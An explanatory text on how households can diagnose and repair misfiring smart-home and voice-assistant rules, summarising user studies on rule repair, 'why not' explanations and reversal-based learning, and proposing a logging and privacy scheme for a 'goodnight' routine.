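Testing won't catch every misfire, so somebody will have to change some rules later. Earlier research, such as *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, which covered ten classes of bug, asked people to predict what faulty rules would do. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published the first study to follow users from noticing a fault to fixing it. Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated house with 162 devices. None of the rules started with speech. Each participant had five faults to repair, such as a blind that opened in the dark and an entrance gate that sometimes stayed open all night.

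Ten people edited the rules by hand, as they would in current products. Another ten marked on a timeline which events should or should not have happened, and a tool then suggested repairs. The last ten only told the tool which device and action were wrong. The tool inferred when the mistakes had happened from the actions people had reversed, for example when someone closed a shade within a minute of a rule opening it.

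Both tools looked for repairs that add or remove a condition, add or delete a rule, or change a setting such as a time. They replayed the house's history with each possible change and kept those that would have fixed at least 30% of the mistakes. Then they ranked them:

score = missing actions restored + unwanted actions cancelled − wanted actions cancelled − 0.25 × extra actions added

Suppose the goodnight rule has run correctly on 14 nights and by mistake at nap time on three afternoons. Adding "only after nine" would have prevented the three mistakes and nothing else, so it scores 3. Deleting the rule would also have prevented the 14 correct runs, so it scores 3 − 14 = −11.

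On four of the five tasks, no more than two in ten people working by hand fully solved the problem. Five in ten solved the easiest task, which needed only a different time. Compared with people working by hand, those who marked the timeline did significantly better on three tasks, and those whose reversals the tool analysed did significantly better on one. Marking the timeline took about 11 minutes a task, compared with five by hand and six with the tool that analysed reversals.

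The tool that relied on reversals failed when nobody was there to reverse anything. People discovered the open gate only the next morning, and the tool didn't suggest a correct repair in any of the ten sessions on that task. A missed "goodnight" is similar, because the user is asleep while the door is unlocked. The assistant can't learn about that mistake from the user's behaviour at the time, so the user needs a way to report it the next morning.

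Zhang and colleagues identified 16 obstacles, from overlooking when a fault occurred to misunderstanding what a repair would do. Among people working by hand, the most common was confusion over the parts of a rule, such as mistaking a momentary event for a lasting state. This occurred in 21 of their 50 sessions, and all 21 failed. People with the same confusion who used the tools succeeded in 26 of 43 sessions, because they had to choose a repair rather than invent one.

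Some participants thought one rule would block another. For example, they added a rule to close the blind at ten and expected it to stop another rule from opening the blind later. Someone repairing the goodnight rule could make the same mistake by adding a second rule that turns the lights back on at nap time. Programming experience also caused difficulty. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop to keep checking it, which the rules didn't allow.

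Users can also make mistakes when choosing a repair. Participants misread a rule or a device name in 46 of the 100 sessions with a tool, but in only one of the 50 without one, perhaps because they hadn't written the suggested rules themselves. In ten sessions they rejected every correct repair. The tools could show what a repair would have changed in the past, but participants looked at this display in only nine sessions. A home assistant should therefore describe these changes unprompted: "If I'd had this condition last week, the lights would have stayed on at Tuesday's nap, and every bedtime would have worked as usual."

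### Asking why a rule ran or did not run

Before choosing a repair, the user needs to know what went wrong. *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications*, by Manca, Paternò and colleagues, describes a tool with "why" and "why not" buttons. The user enters an imagined situation, such as a time and a temperature, and the tool shows which rules would run. The "why" button highlights the parts of a rule that the situation satisfies, and "why not" marks the parts that fail, including a mismatch between an event and a state.

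Twenty people who were not professional developers tried to correct three sets of rules, without the tool and then with it.

| Fault | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen light rules too narrow | 17 | 19 |
| Event and state confused in a rule for blinds | 2 | 8 |
| Two conflicting rules for a light | 8 | 20 |

All the participants worked without the tool first, so part of the improvement may come from trying the same problem a second time. The tool probably helped most with conflicts, since it displays them directly. Even with the tool, 12 of the 20 participants couldn't distinguish the event from the state.

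When an assistant doesn't respond to a phrase, "why not" is the more useful question. If it missed a "goodnight", it might answer, "I heard 'night-night', which isn't on your list." The assistant must base this answer on a record of what happened, because a language model asked the next morning why it decided an utterance wasn't a command may give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

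Another kind of answer describes what would have had to be different. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) presents software that generates such explanations for three situations: something unwanted happened, something expected didn't happen, or something else happened instead. The software compares the actual result with the one the user expected and searches for a small change that would have produced the expected result. It prefers changes that people can make themselves, so it won't suggest different weather if there is an alternative, and it never lists more than three.

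In a study with 17 people, neither "because" nor "would have" explanations were the clear favourite. Participants found "because" explanations easier to read, rating their language 4.24 on average compared with 2.94 for "would have" explanations. They preferred "because" under time pressure, and tended to prefer "would have" when they wanted to change the result. An assistant could give a short "because" explanation at bedtime and wait until morning to suggest, with a "would have" explanation, what to change.

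A correct explanation of this kind can still be useless for repairing a rule. In one example from the paper, Alice walks into a living room that she wants dark and finds the lamp on. The software's explanation is, "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." That is true, but Alice wants to be in the room. Leaving it would not change the rule, and a household with a misfiring rule usually needs to change the rule.

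### Learning from what people undo

The tools that Zhang and colleagues tested build on an earlier system, Trace2TAP, which proposes rules based on how people use their devices. If people keep reversing what a rule does, Trace2TAP proposes a changed version.

In one office, Trace2TAP had suggested turning off the lamp once the door had been closed for three minutes, which normally meant that the occupant had gone home. But the occupant sometimes closed the door to concentrate, and then had to turn the lamp back on. After several reversals, Trace2TAP proposed adding the condition that the motion sensor detects no movement. To find such a condition, it separates the actions the user accepted from those the user reversed, then searches for conditions that would have kept most of the accepted actions and prevented enough of the reversed ones.

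Researchers tested Trace2TAP in seven other offices, where people often chose the rules it ranked highest. Those were new rules, not repairs, so the study provides little evidence of how well the repairs work.

For the goodnight rule, the method could find the condition "only after nine" from a few reversals at nap time. It would struggle with misfires caused by speech, because a history of lights and doors doesn't include who spoke or to whom. If a television character set off the rule on three evenings, the best condition the method could find might be "while the television is off". This would prevent those misfires, but the rule would also ignore an owner who says "goodnight" while the television is still on.

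A reversal is also ambiguous. Someone who turns the light back on a minute after saying "Alexa, goodnight" may have been looking for their glasses. The assistant should wait for repeated reversals and then propose a repair for the user to approve. For a lock or an alarm, where one mistake is serious, it should ask after the first reversal.

Language models can already repair many formatting errors in home automation files. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SmartHomeSecure*, inserted formatting errors, such as wrong indentation or missing quotation marks, into 100 real configuration files from Home Assistant, an open-source home automation platform. Three of the four models they tested found every error and repaired between 87% and 93% of them. A goodnight rule that runs at nap time is correctly formatted, so a tool that checks the format would not detect the problem.

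### Tracing one misfire

Five questions, asked in order, lead from a misfire to a repair.

| Question | Example of a fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant hear? | It took "good light" for "goodnight" | A new phrase |
| Which rule matched, and how? | "I had a good night" matched by meaning | A counterexample |
| Why did it judge this to be a command? | It treated a farewell to a toddler at two o'clock as a command | An extra condition |
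| Who spoke? | The voice came from the television | A change of permission |
| Was the rule still current? | The sister went home a week ago | Deletion |

The order matters because an early error makes the later answers misleading. For example, if the recogniser turned "good light" into "goodnight", the matching step worked correctly, and adding a counterexample for "goodnight" would break the rule.

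Suppose the lights go out and the doors lock at 8.14 one evening while the family is watching a film. The log shows that somebody had just asked for the weather, so the device was still listening. It correctly heard "goodnight" and matched the phrase literally. A model estimated a 0.96 probability that it was a command. The voice matched nobody in the household, and the rule was current. The fault is in the fourth step, where the assistant ran a rule that locks doors for an unknown voice. The household should require a recognised adult for this rule. Changing the phrase would also have prevented the misfire, but everyone would have had to learn a new one.

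The same questions lead to different repairs when a rule fails to fire. If the assistant heard "night-night" correctly but found no match, the user can add it as an alternative. If it rejected the owner's voice, the owner may need to record a new voice profile. If all five answers are right and the door is still unlocked, the fault is in the lock or its connection.

After any repair, the assistant should add the misfire to the test set and run the whole set again, because a repair can cause new errors. For example, requiring a recognised voice stops the television from triggering a rule, but it may also prevent the user's partner from triggering it when they have a cold.

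After deleting a rule, the user should say its trigger phrase again to check that nothing happens. *Helion* reports that routines users had deleted in the SmartThings app kept running in the background, and that users could remove them only through a separate website for developers.

### What the log must keep

Existing products record some of the information this procedure needs. Home Assistant's *Testing automations* describes a trace of each run that lists what triggered the automation, the conditions checked and the result of each action. Amazon's *Set a Custom Action in an Alexa Routine* directs users to the Voice History in the Alexa app to see what Alexa heard. IFTTT's *About troubleshooting* recommends an activity feed that shows error messages. Error messages help with a failed connection but not with a false firing, in which the software runs the rule as written.

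To answer all five questions, each log entry must record the time, device, transcript, detector score, and whether a wake word came first. It must also record the matching rule and its version at the time, the estimated probability of a command, the voice check result, and the response from each lock or light. A later "undo" should go in the same entry.

Missed firings are harder to record. According to Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations*, an automation that is turned off leaves no new trace when its trigger occurs. Users can't find out why the door stayed unlocked from a log that contains only completed runs, so the assistant must also record utterances that almost started a rule.

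Old traces can disappear before anyone needs them. In a forum thread, *Automation traces missing*, Home Assistant users explain that the system keeps five traces by default and that frequent runs can push out older ones. If the goodnight rule misfired on Saturday afternoon and then ran every night, the trace of the misfire would be gone by Thursday morning.

Keeping more data reduces privacy. If the assistant in the example household listened without a wake word and recorded every "goodnight", more than 80% of its log would be private conversation. The log would also include guests and children who never agreed to be recorded. Even entries without any words show when people go to bed and which nights they spend elsewhere.

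A household can reduce this privacy risk by keeping the log on the device and giving each kind of data its own time limit. Recordings reveal the most, but they are the only way to check whether someone said "good light". The assistant could delete them after 24 hours unless someone reports a misfire, since people usually notice a bedtime mistake by morning. It could keep transcripts for a week, and scores and rule versions for a few months. Weekly counts of false firings, missed firings and questions contain no speech, so the assistant can keep them for as long as the rule exists.

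The log also shouldn't become a way for one partner to watch another. To diagnose the film scene misfire, the household needs to know only that the voice was unrecognised. For most other faults, the assistant can record "a recognised adult" instead of a name. It should keep any use of a private emergency phrase out of the shared log and show it only to the person who taught the phrase.
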